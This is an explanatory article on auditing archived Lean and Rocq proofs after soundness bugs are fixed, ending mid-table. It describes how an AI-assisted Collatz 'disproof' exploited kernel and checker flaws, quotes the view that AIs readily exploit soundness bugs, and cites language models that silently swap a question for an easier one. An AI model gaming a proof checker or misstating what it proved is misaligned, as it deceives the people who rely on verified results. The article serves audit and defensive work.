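# Auditing archived formal proofs after a proof checker bug is fixed

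## Proof checkers, their bugs, and what an audit has to decide

A proof checker is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows the rules of a fixed logic. Mathematicians use proof checkers to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to show that software meets its specification. People tend to rely on the checker's result instead of reading the proof, so if it accepts an invalid proof, quite possibly nobody will look at that proof again. After developers fix a bug that let invalid proofs through, the archive still contains proofs that the old version accepted. An audit checks whether any of those proofs passed only because of the bug.

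### From source text to the kernel

Harrison's *Formal Proof* describes a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language that "admits only a fixed repertoire of stylized steps", so that a purely mechanical process can verify it. Proof assistants are programs that check such proofs and help people write them. Lean is a convenient example because its developers fixed several serious checking flaws in the summer of 2026 and documented them publicly.

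A Lean user writes a proof as source text that leaves out most of the detail, and Lean fills it in. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the process. A parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then turns the tree into a term in a much simpler core language. To do this, it expands abbreviations, works out whatever the user left implicit, and runs tactics, which are small programs that build pieces of proof. The kernel then checks the term and makes the final decision to accept or reject it.

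In the core language, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. To check a proof, the kernel computes the term's type and compares it with the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, lists the checks for each declaration (a named definition, theorem, axiom or data type). The name must be new, and the statement must be a type with no free variables. For a theorem, the kernel also infers the type of the proof term and tests whether it equals the stated type under the logic's own notion of equality. If it does, the kernel adds the theorem to the environment, a table of accepted declarations, and later proofs can cite it by name.

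Some proof assistants don't keep proof terms. In the older LCF design, which *50 years of proof assistants* traces from Edinburgh in the 1970s onwards, the kernel is a protected data type, and the only way to obtain a theorem is to apply an inference rule to axioms or other theorems. Such a system need not record the steps of a proof. If it doesn't, an auditor has to run the source again.

The division is meant to let the elaborator be large and full of mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel rejects the bad terms those mistakes produce. The same reasoning covers metaprograms, which are user code that runs while a proof is being built and can construct internal terms directly. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says that such code needs no trust at all, provided that readers export the finished proof and check it separately. That holds only if the kernel's own checks are complete. *Postmortem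 for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the Lean developers' account of a flaw they fixed in July 2026. By that account, the elaborator caught the ill-typed term, but the kernel had no check at that spot. Someone writing ordinary source could not reach the gap, but a metaprogram that passed its declaration directly to the kernel could.

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof that its logic does not allow. Keeping the kernel small helps, though how much is hard to say. Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel over its whole release history. For Lean 4, the developers kept the C++ kernel and extended it, largely for speed, with arithmetic on very large numbers and support for more elaborate data types. These extensions introduced several bugs, and Carneiro doubts that testing alone would have caught them. Soundness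 bugs tend to involve error conditions that the developer never thought of, so nobody writes tests for them.

### Axioms and proofs of False

An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: that equivalent propositions are equal, that related elements become equal in a quotient, and a version of the axiom of choice. Users can declare others. Lean also treats `sorry`, the placeholder for an unwritten proof, as an axiom. An axiom report is a tool's list of all the axioms, including `sorry`, that a theorem depends on. The Lean Language Reference explains that this list includes axioms the theorem depends on through other theorems.

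A soundness bug acts rather like an undeclared axiom. For the July flaw, Lutra Security's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) describes a proof of False "that carries no axioms".

In a proof checker, False is a proposition designed to have no proof. An accepted proof of False is an accepted proof of a contradiction, and every statement follows from it. For the textbook argument, suppose a checker has accepted both P and not-P, and let Q be any statement. From P it follows that P or Q holds. Not-P rules out P, so Q holds. Lean uses a different argument. To prove Q from an element of a data type, it is enough to prove Q for each way of constructing such an element. False is a data type with no constructors, so there are no cases to prove and the proof of Q is complete.

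This is why the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warn that a metaprogram could obtain "a proof of False, or any other theorem". The words "or any other theorem" are logically redundant, but they matter to an auditor. A missing check on an obscure kind of data type can let the checker accept an invalid proof about prime numbers or a compression library, so an auditor can't tell from a theorem's subject whether its proof relied on the bug.

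### What an archive holds

An archive of formal proofs usually contains some mixture of four things, and they are worth different amounts to an auditor.

Source files contain what the author wrote. Rebuilding them runs the author's metaprograms, and a newer elaborator may produce different internal terms from those the old kernel checked, or fail to produce any.

Compiled files (`.olean` files in Lean) store the terms themselves, laid out as they were in memory, and are the closest thing to what the old kernel checked. But a declaration's presence in a compiled file does not quite prove that any kernel checked it. The Lean manual describes the normal ways of adding declarations to the environment as all going through the kernel, but warns of metaprograms "jumping through hoops" to add unchecked values.

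An export file is a plain data file of declarations and proof terms. A separate checker can read it without running the author's code, so it is the safest of these to handle when the author is a stranger.

The fourth item is the record of which checker version accepted each proof, and it is the easiest to lose. Every soundness bug has an exposure window, the range of versions (and so of dates) in which the flaw was present. Lutra Security gives the July window as every version before 4.32.2, plus 4.33.0-rc1, a trial build that still had the flaw despite its higher number. A note that a proof "checked in Lean 4.33" would therefore not show whether the version used had the flaw.

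### What makes a proof affected

An archived proof is affected if the kernel in use at the time accepted it even though the rules of the logic do not allow it. A proof that correctly uses the feature containing the bug is not affected, nor is an invalid proof that the old kernel rejected.

The second half of the definition refers to the rules and not to any program, so the rules must be written down somewhere. Lean's rules exist on paper and, in part, as formal definitions. Carneiro writes them out separately from the kernel's code, specifying when a term has a type and when two terms are equal. He states openly that this account does not yet specify exactly which new equations a valid declaration of an inductive type (a data type given by listing its constructors) may add. This gap hardly matters for most theorems, but the July flaw was in the treatment of nested inductive types, where the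 type being defined appears inside another type. In that area, what the rules allow still depends partly on the judgement of the people who know the system best. The definition also assumes that the logic itself is consistent. If it were not, a proof of False could obey every rule, and the definition would not cover it. Carneiro's earlier consistency proof, relative to set theory with some large-cardinal assumptions, no longer applies directly to the extended logic of Lean 4, although the developers classify the July flaw as an error in the implementation and not in the theory.

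Auditors can't run a definition over an archive, so in practice they check whether the repaired kernel rejects the proof. This check is useful, but its result can differ from the definition's in either direction.

A repaired kernel may still accept an affected proof, because the developers removed only one known flaw. On 22 July 2026, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, version 4.32.2 fixed a different soundness bug. Anyone who re-checked an archive between the two releases would have used a repaired kernel that still accepted proofs of False. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) followed on 21 August, with a kernel that rejects a further class of inductive declarations that could previously escape its checks.

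Rejection by a repaired kernel does not prove that a proof is invalid either. Carneiro's written rules make equality transitive, so if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. According to the language manual, Lean's equality can fail to be transitive in practice, and someone can construct terms on which the type checker never finishes. The manual calls the transitivity failures "exceedingly rare" and reports no known case of the checker running forever except on code written to make it do so. Still, a valid proof can in principle fail under a new kernel because the new code compares terms in a different order or runs out of time. A valid archived proof that the audit flags or the repaired kernel rejects is a false alarm. Someone has to inspect the term and find the rule it breaks before calling the proof affected.

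### Use, intent and truth

If the auditor finds that the proof did depend on the flaw, two more questions remain open. Reports of such incidents often fail to separate them from the question of whether the proof depended on the flaw.

Affected proofs can be deliberate or accidental. An exploit is an affected proof that a person or a machine built to use the flaw. An affected proof can also arise by accident, when a buggy tactic emits an ill-formed term and the kernel lacks the check that would have stopped it. Both kinds are equally invalid, but intent affects what else an auditor should expect to find. Someone who set out to deceive may have covered the traces, while a buggy tactic will have made the same mistake wherever people used it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest from malicious proofs and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious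 ones. This seems a sensible rule for choosing precautions, but it isn't evidence of what the machine was trying to do.

The other question is whether the theorem is true. An invalid proof is no evidence against its conclusion. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its marks of approval beside a short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The flaw was in a low-level string-slicing function outside the kernel, so this example doesn't quite fit the definition of an affected proof given above. In the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, by contrast, the accepted statement concerned an open problem, which remained open after the proof was exposed. For an archive, the practical question is whether someone can prove the theorem again by legitimate means, which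 will often be easy.

### How the damage spreads

An invented library of five theorems about whole numbers shows what one affected proof means for the others. A metaprogram generated the proof of `odd_sq`, and the checker accepted the proof term because a check was missing. The other four proofs are ordinary.

| Theorem | Statement | Cites | Its own proof | Standing after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
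| `even_add` | The sum of two even numbers is even | nothing | valid | sound |
| `even_sq` | The square of an even number is even | `even_add` | valid | sound |
| `odd_sq` | The square of an odd number is odd | nothing | invalid | affected |
| `even_of_sq` | If n² is even, then n is even | `odd_sq` | valid, given `odd_sq` | unsupported |
| `sqrt2` | No fraction squares to 2 | `even_of_sq` | valid, given `even_of_sq` | unsupported |

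The proof of `even_of_sq` uses `odd_sq` to show that if n were odd, n² would be odd too. That step is valid. When the kernel checked it, it looked up the statement of `odd_sq` in the environment and did not recheck its proof. `sqrt2` does not cite `odd_sq` directly but depends on it through `even_of_sq`. A flaw in a theorem's proof affects the theorems that depend on it, not the ones it cites, so `even_add` and `even_sq` are unaffected.

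The library contains one affected proof and three theorems without adequate support, and an audit should keep the two counts separate. A repaired kernel that checks the library in order, leaving out whatever it rejects, would reject all three theorems, `odd_sq` for breaking a rule and the other two for citing results that were left out. Counting these as three affected proofs would overstate the problem. An auditor who checked only `sqrt2`, assuming everything it cites, would find no failure and understate the problem.

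The repair here takes one line. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square is 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd. Replacing the bad proof with an ordinary one along these lines also repairs the two later theorems without any edits to them, because they rely only on the statement.

A false statement causes a worse problem. If the metaprogram had "proved" that the square of every odd number is even, no valid proof could replace it, and combining it with 1² = 1 would give a proof of False. An ill-formed data type in place of `odd_sq` would be worse still, because later theorems would mention that type in their statements, and changing their proofs could not repair them as written. Either problem could also affect many theorems, since the Lean project counts more than 270,000 formalized theorems by over 750 contributors, and a great many theorems can depend on one basic lemma.

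### Wrong statements

The problems above involve proofs that fail to establish their theorems. A theorem can also have a valid proof but not state what was intended.

Suppose `sqrt2` had instead stated that (p / q)² is never 2 for natural numbers p and q. Division of natural numbers in Lean discards the remainder, so p / q is a whole number and the theorem means only that no whole number squares to 2, even though the statement looks right. The proof is valid and every correct kernel will accept it, so re-checking cannot reveal the mistake in the statement.

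Such mistakes can also be deliberate, or made by language models. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, complains of language models that replace a question with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. *Type Checking in Lean 4* mentions deliberate versions, in which someone redefines a term deep in the dependencies, where no referee is likely to look, or uses lookalike characters so that an altered definition prints like the original. These declarations obey the logic, so a minimal kernel gives no protection against them. Tools that compare a proved statement with a trusted copy help a good deal, but a person still has to write the trusted copy, and the tools won't catch a mistake in it. To find a misstated theorem, someone has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on and work out what they mean.

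## A worked case: the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. It has been open for nearly a century, despite the extensive testing that Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions. A disproof would have to show that at least one starting number never reaches 1.

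In July 2026 Lean accepted a disproof. It was an exploit of the kernel flaw that the developers fixed in Lean 4.32.2.

### From the repository to the repair

Ramana Kumar published the proof, which he had produced with AI assistance, on 25 July in a repository called CollatzLean. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported it to the Lean developers as issue #14576. The reduction helped to show where the fault lay, because a proof of False that uses no axioms cannot be explained by a misstated conjecture or an odd definition of "reaches 1". The kernel would have been right to accept a long argument about the Collatz procedure that had either of those flaws.

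Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, published a postmortem on 1 August, which skybrian quotes at length. His team pushed a fix, #14577, one hour after Gopinathan's report, and merged it after Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. Lean 4.32.2 is dated 28 July, the same day as the report. Its release notes in the Lean Language Reference credit Kumar with discovering the flaw and Gopinathan with reporting it.

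Some reports from the following days contained errors that could mislead an auditor. On 2 August, Brossard (2026) alerted an open-source security mailing list in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*. He wrote that the bug affected versions up to 4.31.0 and that no stable release contained the fix, but 4.32.2, which did, had been out for several days. An auditor relying on his message would have skipped proofs checked with 4.32.1, which still had the flaw.

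### How an argument escaped checking

Trees are the usual example of a nested inductive type. One can define a tree as a node that holds a list of smaller trees, so `Tree` appears as the parameter of `List`, the type of the list's elements.

To check such a definition, the kernel first removes the nesting. It makes an auxiliary type, here called `TreeList`, by copying the constructors of `List` with `Tree` filled in. A `TreeList` is either empty or a tree followed by another `TreeList`. The kernel then replaces `List Tree` with `TreeList` throughout the definition. This leaves two types that refer to each other directly, which the kernel can check with its ordinary rules. It then translates back so that later proofs can use `List Tree` as written.

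Users rarely notice any of this. Baskakov (2024), in *argument has type _nested*, ran into it while defining the terms of a small programming language. One of his constructors took a list of record entries and a proof that no two entries had the same key. Lean reported an error saying that the list had type `_nested.List_1`, which was the auxiliary type and appeared nowhere in his code. The message shows that the kernel had already made the replacement when it type-checked his constructor.

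That order matters when a type has what de Moura calls a phantom parameter, one that none of its constructors' fields mention. For example, a hypothetical type `Box` has two parameters, a type of contents and a colour, and one constructor, which takes an item of the contents type. No field stores the colour, which only makes `Box Nat red` a different type from `Box Nat blue`. Phantom parameters are legitimate, and programmers use them to prevent mistakes such as adding metres to feet.

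Now suppose that the definition of `Tree` contains `Box Tree red`:

1. The kernel copies the constructor of `Box` with `Tree` filled in. The resulting auxiliary type, `TreeBox`, has one constructor, which takes a tree. The colour does not appear in it, because the original constructor never mentioned the colour.
2. The kernel replaces `Box Tree red` with `TreeBox` and checks the result, which is in order.
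3. The kernel translates back and adds the definition to the environment, with `Box Tree red` restored.

If the definition had said `Box Tree 7`, it would have been ill-typed, because 7 is a number and not a colour. The unrepaired kernel would still have removed the 7 in step 1, checked the definition without it in step 2, and put it back in step 3 into a declaration that now counted as checked. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* traces the missing check to `environment::add_inductive`, the kernel function that adds inductive types. The fix makes the kernel type-check the arguments of the nested occurrence as well.

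To get from an ill-typed term to a proof of False, someone needs a term that makes the kernel go wrong when it computes with it later, which a stray 7 probably would not do. CollatzLean used a malformed projection. A projection takes one field out of a structure, such as the first component of a pair, and the term records the name of the structure it reads from. According to *Test "nested-unused-param"* on Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs many Lean checkers on a shared collection of valid and invalid proofs, this projection named one structure but was applied to a value of an unrelated one. If a kernel accepts such a term, it can treat a value of one type as a value of another.

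Brossard and VulnCheck both describe the kernel's failure to reject the mismatched projection as part of the flaw. The Arena's account is more convincing because it fits both the postmortem and the fix. It calls the projection "merely the payload" and locates the flaw in the unchecked parameter. An auditor who searched an archive only for mismatched projections could therefore miss an exploit that hid some other ill-typed term in the same place.

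The fix type-checks the arguments, but a user called arthur-adjedj pointed out in the discussion of #14577 that this does not catch every irregularity in them. In his example, a parameter that should stay the same throughout a definition changes inside an argument that no field uses. The changed value has the right type, so the example passes the new check. Nobody is known to have derived False from this, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* allows a checker to accept or reject the example. In one round of results, the official release accepted it and the nightly build rejected it. An archived definition of this kind could therefore fail under a newer kernel even if nobody can show that it can be used to prove something false.

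### Why it took a metaprogram

The elaborator compares each argument with the parameter it fills, so it would have rejected `Box Tree 7` in a source file. The missing kernel check therefore made no difference in ordinary use, which may be why nobody had noticed the omission.

A metaprogram can skip the elaborator and reach the kernel without doing anything suspicious. Brossard used the flaw to build his own proof of 0 = 1 and noted that his code left the kernel's checking switched on, tampered with no compiled files and used `addDecl`, the regular checked route into the environment. Searching a project for attempts to bypass the kernel would have found nothing, because the declaration went through the kernel and was accepted.

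The flaw fixed six days earlier was less serious in this respect. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.1, an attacker could exploit it only with a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Re-checking the finished proof in a separate process removes that danger. With #14576, the fault was in the declaration itself, so once a metaprogram had built it, anyone could save it to an export file, and a fresh kernel on another machine would also accept it if that kernel lacked the same check. The Lean Language Reference warns that the exploit worked even against comparator, the tool that the Lean project recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Later release notes add an exception for people who also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

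### What each check reported

Several ordinary checks accepted the Collatz proof or a proof built on the same flaw. The evidence comes from three files: CollatzLean, Brossard's proof of 0 = 1, and the test case that the Arena made from the reported bug.

| Check | File | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for `sorry` | CollatzLean | none found |
| Axiom report | CollatzLean and 0 = 1 | no axioms |
| Unrepaired Lean kernel | CollatzLean and 0 = 1 | accepted |
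| Replay with the unrepaired kernel | 0 = 1 | accepted |
| nanoda, about a week out of date | CollatzLean | accepted |
| nanoda, later version | Arena test | rejected |
| Repaired Lean kernel | Arena test | rejected |
| lean4lean, later version | Arena test | rejected |

The search for `sorry` and the axiom report correctly showed that the proof had no unfinished steps and declared no assumptions. Its fault was an ill-typed data type, which neither check tests for. An empty axiom report is slightly odd for a serious theorem in number theory, since most Lean mathematics uses at least one of the three standard axioms. But an exploit can easily include those axioms too, so their presence wouldn't show that a proof is valid.

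Brossard replayed the proof with `leanchecker`, which sends stored declarations through Lean's kernel again. He ran the replay with Lean 4.31.0, having first compiled the proof at Lean's strictest level of kernel checking. A replay can catch a declaration that reached a compiled file without passing through the kernel. In this case, the kernel had already examined the declaration, and the replay ran the same kernel code with the same check missing.

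More surprisingly, nanoda also accepted the proof. It is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* recommends it for cross-checking the official one. The Lean kernel accepted the proof because it skipped the argument containing the bad term. De Moura explains that nanoda did check that argument but found a projection there, and the old version of nanoda did not verify the structure name in a projection, so it wrongly accepted the term.

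Nanoda no longer had this flaw when Kumar published his repository. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report on Lean, so it dates from about 21 July. Anyone who ran CollatzLean through an up-to-date nanoda on the day it appeared should have seen a rejection, even though every release of the official kernel still accepted the proof. The two checkers agreed only because the copy of nanoda was a week out of date. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as people keep both checkers up to date.

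At the time, even the latest version of the checker lean4lean would not have caught the false disproof. Its handling of inductive types is ported from the official kernel, so it lacked the same check. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation" because of this porting.

In the Lean Kernel Arena's published results for the test, 15 of 19 entries rejected the invalid declaration. An old official release, 4.28.0, and an entry named "parse-only" accepted it, one checker declined the test, and another crashed. By late November 2026 the Arena listed 36 checkers, of which 31 rejected the declaration, four declined it or ran out of time, and one still accepted it. Evidently, an independent kernel can also contain this mistake. An auditor should therefore find out how a checker handles known bad proofs before relying on its agreement.

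### How one proof came to use two bugs

De Moura reports two opinions about how the proof came to exploit two flaws that surfaced about a week apart. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda flaw. Breitner suggests that strong models able to find the Lean flaw had recently become available, which would make it less surprising for several kernel bugs to surface in the same month.

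The flaw fixed in Lean 4.32.1, which Hulin had also found with an AI model's help, gives Breitner's suggestion some support. But the suggestion mainly explains why people were finding bugs at the same time, not why one proof used two of them. That could be a coincidence if a mismatched projection is the most convenient payload for the Lean flaw, because the proof would then have got past the old nanoda by luck. This seems possible, though de Moura described the proof as built to fit both checkers, which suggests something more deliberate.

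If the model saw the report, it probably did so while working on the proof, because the report came only days before CollatzLean appeared and had very little time to enter a model's training data. A model that could run the old nanoda might also have found the flaw on its own by trying ill-typed terms until one passed. A log of the model's session would probably show which happened.

If a model can read a new bug report and write a proof that exploits the bug, then publishing a fix also gives attackers a way to deceive anyone who hasn't installed it, so people need to upgrade sooner. De Moura does not think the episode was a one-off. Brossard quotes him as saying, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

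### Why anyone looked

No check in use on 25 July is known to have flagged CollatzLean. People doubted the proof because of its conclusion, and Gopinathan isolated the flaw within three days.

Lean users had reacted to Collatz claims in this way before. In *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, Sweeney (2025) asked other users about a supposed Lean proof with no `sorry`. Five minutes later, Michael Rothgang replied that a proof of only 140 lines "feels impossible" to him. He was judging the proof's length against the problem's difficulty and had not yet tried to run it. Famous claims can also get official attention. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, the organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared full confidence in it within a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines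 to check new results*.

Most theorems don't get that much scrutiny. Brossard points out that the highest levels of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, call for formal verification and apply to products such as smart-card operating systems. If someone had used the July flaw to "prove" that such a system never leaks a key, the check results would have been the same as for CollatzLean. But the manufacturer, the customer and the certifier would all want the conclusion to be true, and it might well be true, so probably no one would have spent three days looking for the mistake.

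Experts may miss a subtle exploit even when the claim it supports is surprising. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that a flawed AI-generated proof will withstand at least 48 hours of expert attention. If the July proof had been of a dull theorem, the most likely way to discover the flaw would have been a routine run of an up-to-date nanoda, which would have rejected the malformed projection regardless of the theorem.

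## Working out which archived proofs were exposed

Re-checking every theorem in an archive takes time and, for old projects, a lot of repair work. An audit therefore starts by identifying the exposed proofs, which are those that could have relied on the bug. These proofs need closer checking, but most are presumably valid.

### Finding the exposure window

A build of the checker is in the exposure window if it contains the bug but not the fix. The end of the window is usually easy to find, because the developers know which change fixed the bug and can list the releases that include that change. To find the start, auditors can trace the faulty code back through the version history, or run a proof known to exploit the bug on older and older releases until one rejects it.

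Running the bad proof on old releases can make the window of affected releases look too short, since an old release may reject the proof for an unrelated reason. For example, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, a public list of serious flaws in the proof assistant now called Rocq, includes a flaw in template polymorphism. This feature lets one data type work at several universe levels (the levels that stop a type from containing itself). The developers think the flaw goes back to version 8.1, but they confirmed it only from 8.5, because 8.4 handled universes so differently that their test didn't work there.

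The same feature shows how an auditor can end the exposure window too early. It entered the code in May 2006. The developers repaired a flaw in it in October 2011 and a more general form of that flaw in August 2019. In November 2019 they repaired a variant that the August repair had missed. An auditor who treated the 2011 repair as final would have ended the window eight years too early.

Official notices can also understate the range of affected releases. The release notes for Coq 8.7.2 say a universe bug affects all releases since 8.5, but the critical-bugs list calls it possibly exploitable from 8.1 and marks releases 8.1 to 8.4 as unknown. Fixes can also take years to reach older release series. In May 2008 the developers fixed a flaw in how Coq evaluates terms, but the fix did not reach the 8.0 series until November 2016.

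If the archive records only the date of each check, auditors can rule out only the proofs checked before the flaw entered the code. Proofs checked after the repair may still depend on the flaw, because people go on running old versions.

### The flaw in Rocq's termination check

The security flaw with the public identifier CVE-2026-72703 was in the part of Rocq's kernel that checks whether recursive functions terminate. Without this check, the kernel could accept a function on the natural numbers with f(n) = f(n) + 1. Then f(0) would equal its own successor, which no natural number does, so one could prove False. Rocq therefore requires each recursive call to be on a structurally smaller argument, as when a function that measures a list calls itself on the list without its first element.

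In Rocq, a nested mutual fixpoint is a recursive function that contains helper functions that call one another. Some of the helpers' parameters are uniform, meaning the helpers always pass them along unchanged. The outer function can pass a helper a smaller piece of its own input through a uniform parameter. That piece stays the same however often the helpers call one another, so a helper can safely call the outer function on it.

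According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, the kernel determined which parameters were uniform by checking only the calls a helper made to itself, not the calls between helpers. If the helpers called only each other, the kernel found no calls to check and treated every parameter as uniform, even one that grew on each call. Unlike Lean's July flaw, this one needed no metaprogram, so anyone who could write an ordinary source file could trigger it.

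Coq 8.20, released in the second half of 2024, introduced the flaw, and Rocq 9.2.0, released in March 2026, fixed it. The affected series are therefore 8.20, 9.0 and 9.1. An auditor reading the release notes could easily have missed the flaw. The changelog entry for the fix reads "Fix the detection and treatment of uniform arguments of nested fixpoints" and does not mention an inconsistency, though several entries for 9.1.0 use that word. Rocq (2026) also lists a repair of incorrect termination checking among the highlights of version 9.1.1, which still had this flaw.

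OSV (2026), a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, published the advisory under the same title on 24 August, five months after the repair. Its record gives the window as a range of commits, but OSV derived that range from the version numbers 8.20 and 9.2.0, so it may not mark the exact changes that introduced and repaired the flaw. If Rocq was built from development code between two releases, the auditor should check whether the build includes the repair, pull request #21684.

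Many users ran an affected version because it came with their system. In December 2025 Debian's stable release carried Coq 8.20.1, which is in the affected range, while the previous stable release carried 8.16.1, which predates it. The Rocq Platform bundles the checker with widely used libraries, and its 24 February release uses version 9.0 (Rocq, 2026). A project last checked with 8.20.1 or with that Platform release is exposed if it uses nested mutual fixpoints.

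Maintained libraries have since moved off the affected Rocq versions. Debian's testing distribution had Rocq 9.2.0 by November 2026. In October, Red Hat's bug tracker recorded Fedora updates that moved to Rocq 9.3.0 and included Flocq, a library about floating-point arithmetic. Rocq's developers keep a more precise record, because their release checklist, *release-process.md*, tells them to pin the libraries they test against to exact commits for each release. Rocq Platform maintainers start from those pins when they prepare the next bundle. An auditor can use the 9.2 pins to find which revision of a library the developers tested with the repaired kernel.

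A successful build clears only the revision that someone built. For example, the release notes for *v1.4-9.0.1* of MetaRocq, a formal account of Rocq written in Rocq itself, include the item "Fix the proof using a hole in the guard checker". The hole was an earlier flaw in the termination check, not CVE-2026-72703. An archived copy from before the change may still contain the old proof, even though later revisions build without it.

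A proof that wasn't exposed to one flaw may still have been exposed to another. VulnCheck describes a related flaw in the termination check that was fixed in the same release and affects every version before 9.2.0. That range includes Debian's Coq 8.16.1, which is outside the range for CVE-2026-72703. For another related flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* lists 9.2.0 as the last affected version but adds that the developers had not yet merged a proposed fix. Version 9.2.0 was probably just the newest release at the time, so an auditor shouldn't assume that later versions are unaffected.

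### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Few projects document their past flaws as thoroughly as Rocq. The critical-bugs list distributed with Coq 8.20 has 56 entries going back to version 8.0. Six of the flaws are unrepaired, 49 are repaired, and the developers think nobody could exploit the remaining one. This edition is too old to include CVE-2026-72703. Most entries use the same fields, shown here with an entry about information missing from compiled files (`.vo` files in Rocq).

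| Field | Example entry | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Component | modules, universes | tells the auditor which language features to look for |
| Introduced | presumably 8.2 | start of the window |
| Impacted released versions | 8.2, 8.3, 8.4 | the window, release by release |
| Impacted `coqchk` versions | none | whether Rocq's separate checker for compiled files had the flaw too |
| Fixed in | commits for 8.2, 8.3, 8.4 and the development version | shows which old series have a repaired kernel |
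| Found by | Tassi, by running `coqchk` on the Mathematical Components library | sometimes points to a real project |
| Exploit | requires multiple files, no test provided | a test for the repaired kernel, if one exists |
| Risk | could be exploited by mistake | the developers' guess at how easily the flaw arises |

Some entries are incomplete or inconsistent. One exploit field reads "lost?", and another contains a request to find the example again. One entry gives 8.5 as the version that introduced the flaw but lists only earlier versions as affected.

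The risk field is mostly an estimate of how likely a user was to trigger the flaw by accident. Typical values are "unlikely to be activated by chance" and "moderate risk". In 14 of the 49 repaired entries, the field is blank or contains only question marks. The estimates are a reasonable guide to where to look first in an archive of human work from 2012, but even "unlikely" offers little reassurance if a proof came from someone who was looking for the flaw, or from a language model that tried thousands of proofs until one passed.

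None of the 56 entries names an archived proof that depended on the flaw. The example in the table comes closest because Tassi found that flaw while checking a real library, but the entry does not mention any invalid proofs in the library. This is only weak evidence that real projects were unaffected, because the entry format has no field for damage and the developers wrote the list to track bugs in Coq rather than in other people's proofs. The MetaRocq repair shows that at least one real project contained a proof that relied on a flaw in the termination check.

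For some flaws on the list, an auditor cannot tell from the version number alone whether a proof was exposed. In versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, large-number arithmetic was wrong only on 32-bit machines. Another flaw affected only copies of Coq built with native computation enabled, and a third could appear only in interactive use, not when compiling a whole file. For these flaws, an auditor needs to know the machine, the build options or how the author ran the checker, which archives seldom record.

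### Two kinds of flaw in Lean's release notes

The notes for version 4.33.0 from Lean (2026), dated 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code, six of which concern confirmed or possible soundness bugs. The notes separate flaws that only a malicious metaprogram in the kernel's process could exploit from flaws that survive in an export file. The practical test is whether the flaw could mislead someone using comparator.

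| Fix | What the change checks or repairs | Could the flaw deceive comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| #14498 | variables with no definition inside opaque values, which later proofs can't unfold | no |
| #14607 | further checks for such variables (only a possible soundness bug) | no |
| #14609 | a fault in the module system | no |
| #14616 | names that clash with the kernel's own names for nested types | no |
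| #14577 | arguments to phantom parameters (the Collatz flaw) | yes |
| #14613 | universe levels that may turn out to be Prop, the universe of propositions | yes |

The other six changes mostly add defensive checks, and the notes don't link any of them to a known soundness bug. Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more soundness issues that AI adversarial testing had found (Lean, 2026).

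A "no" in the last column applies to proofs that someone checked with comparator, not to every archived proof. If the author only compiled a project, it is exposed to any of the six flaws whose window it falls inside. If someone also exported the proof and checked it in a separate process at the time, only the two flaws marked "yes" can affect it.

Each flaw outside the kernel needs its own range of affected versions, because an auditor who looked only for kernel changes would miss it. For example, the string-slicing fault behind the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Trail of Bits lists 4.34.0-rc1 as the patched version.

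### A decision procedure

For a single flaw, the auditor can ask four questions about each project, starting with the cheapest.

1. Which version of the checker accepted the project, and which versions accepted the libraries it imports? If all of them are outside the window, the project is not exposed. A missing version counts as inside unless the date rules it out.
2. Does the project, or anything it imports, use the feature that contained the flaw? The description of the feature should be broad. For CVE-2026-72703 it would be any nested mutual fixpoint, not just those that resemble a published exploit. Tactics can generate such functions, so a search of the source text may miss some.
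3. What access did the flaw require? If it needed a malicious metaprogram in the kernel's process, an earlier check in a separate process removes the exposure, provided that the separate checker worked properly. If ordinary source was enough, this question excludes nobody.
4. What has survived? The answer doesn't change whether the proof was exposed, but it determines what the auditor can do next.

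An invented archive of five Rocq projects shows the procedure at work on CVE-2026-72703. None of them imports any libraries.

| Project | Records | Decision |
|---|---|---|
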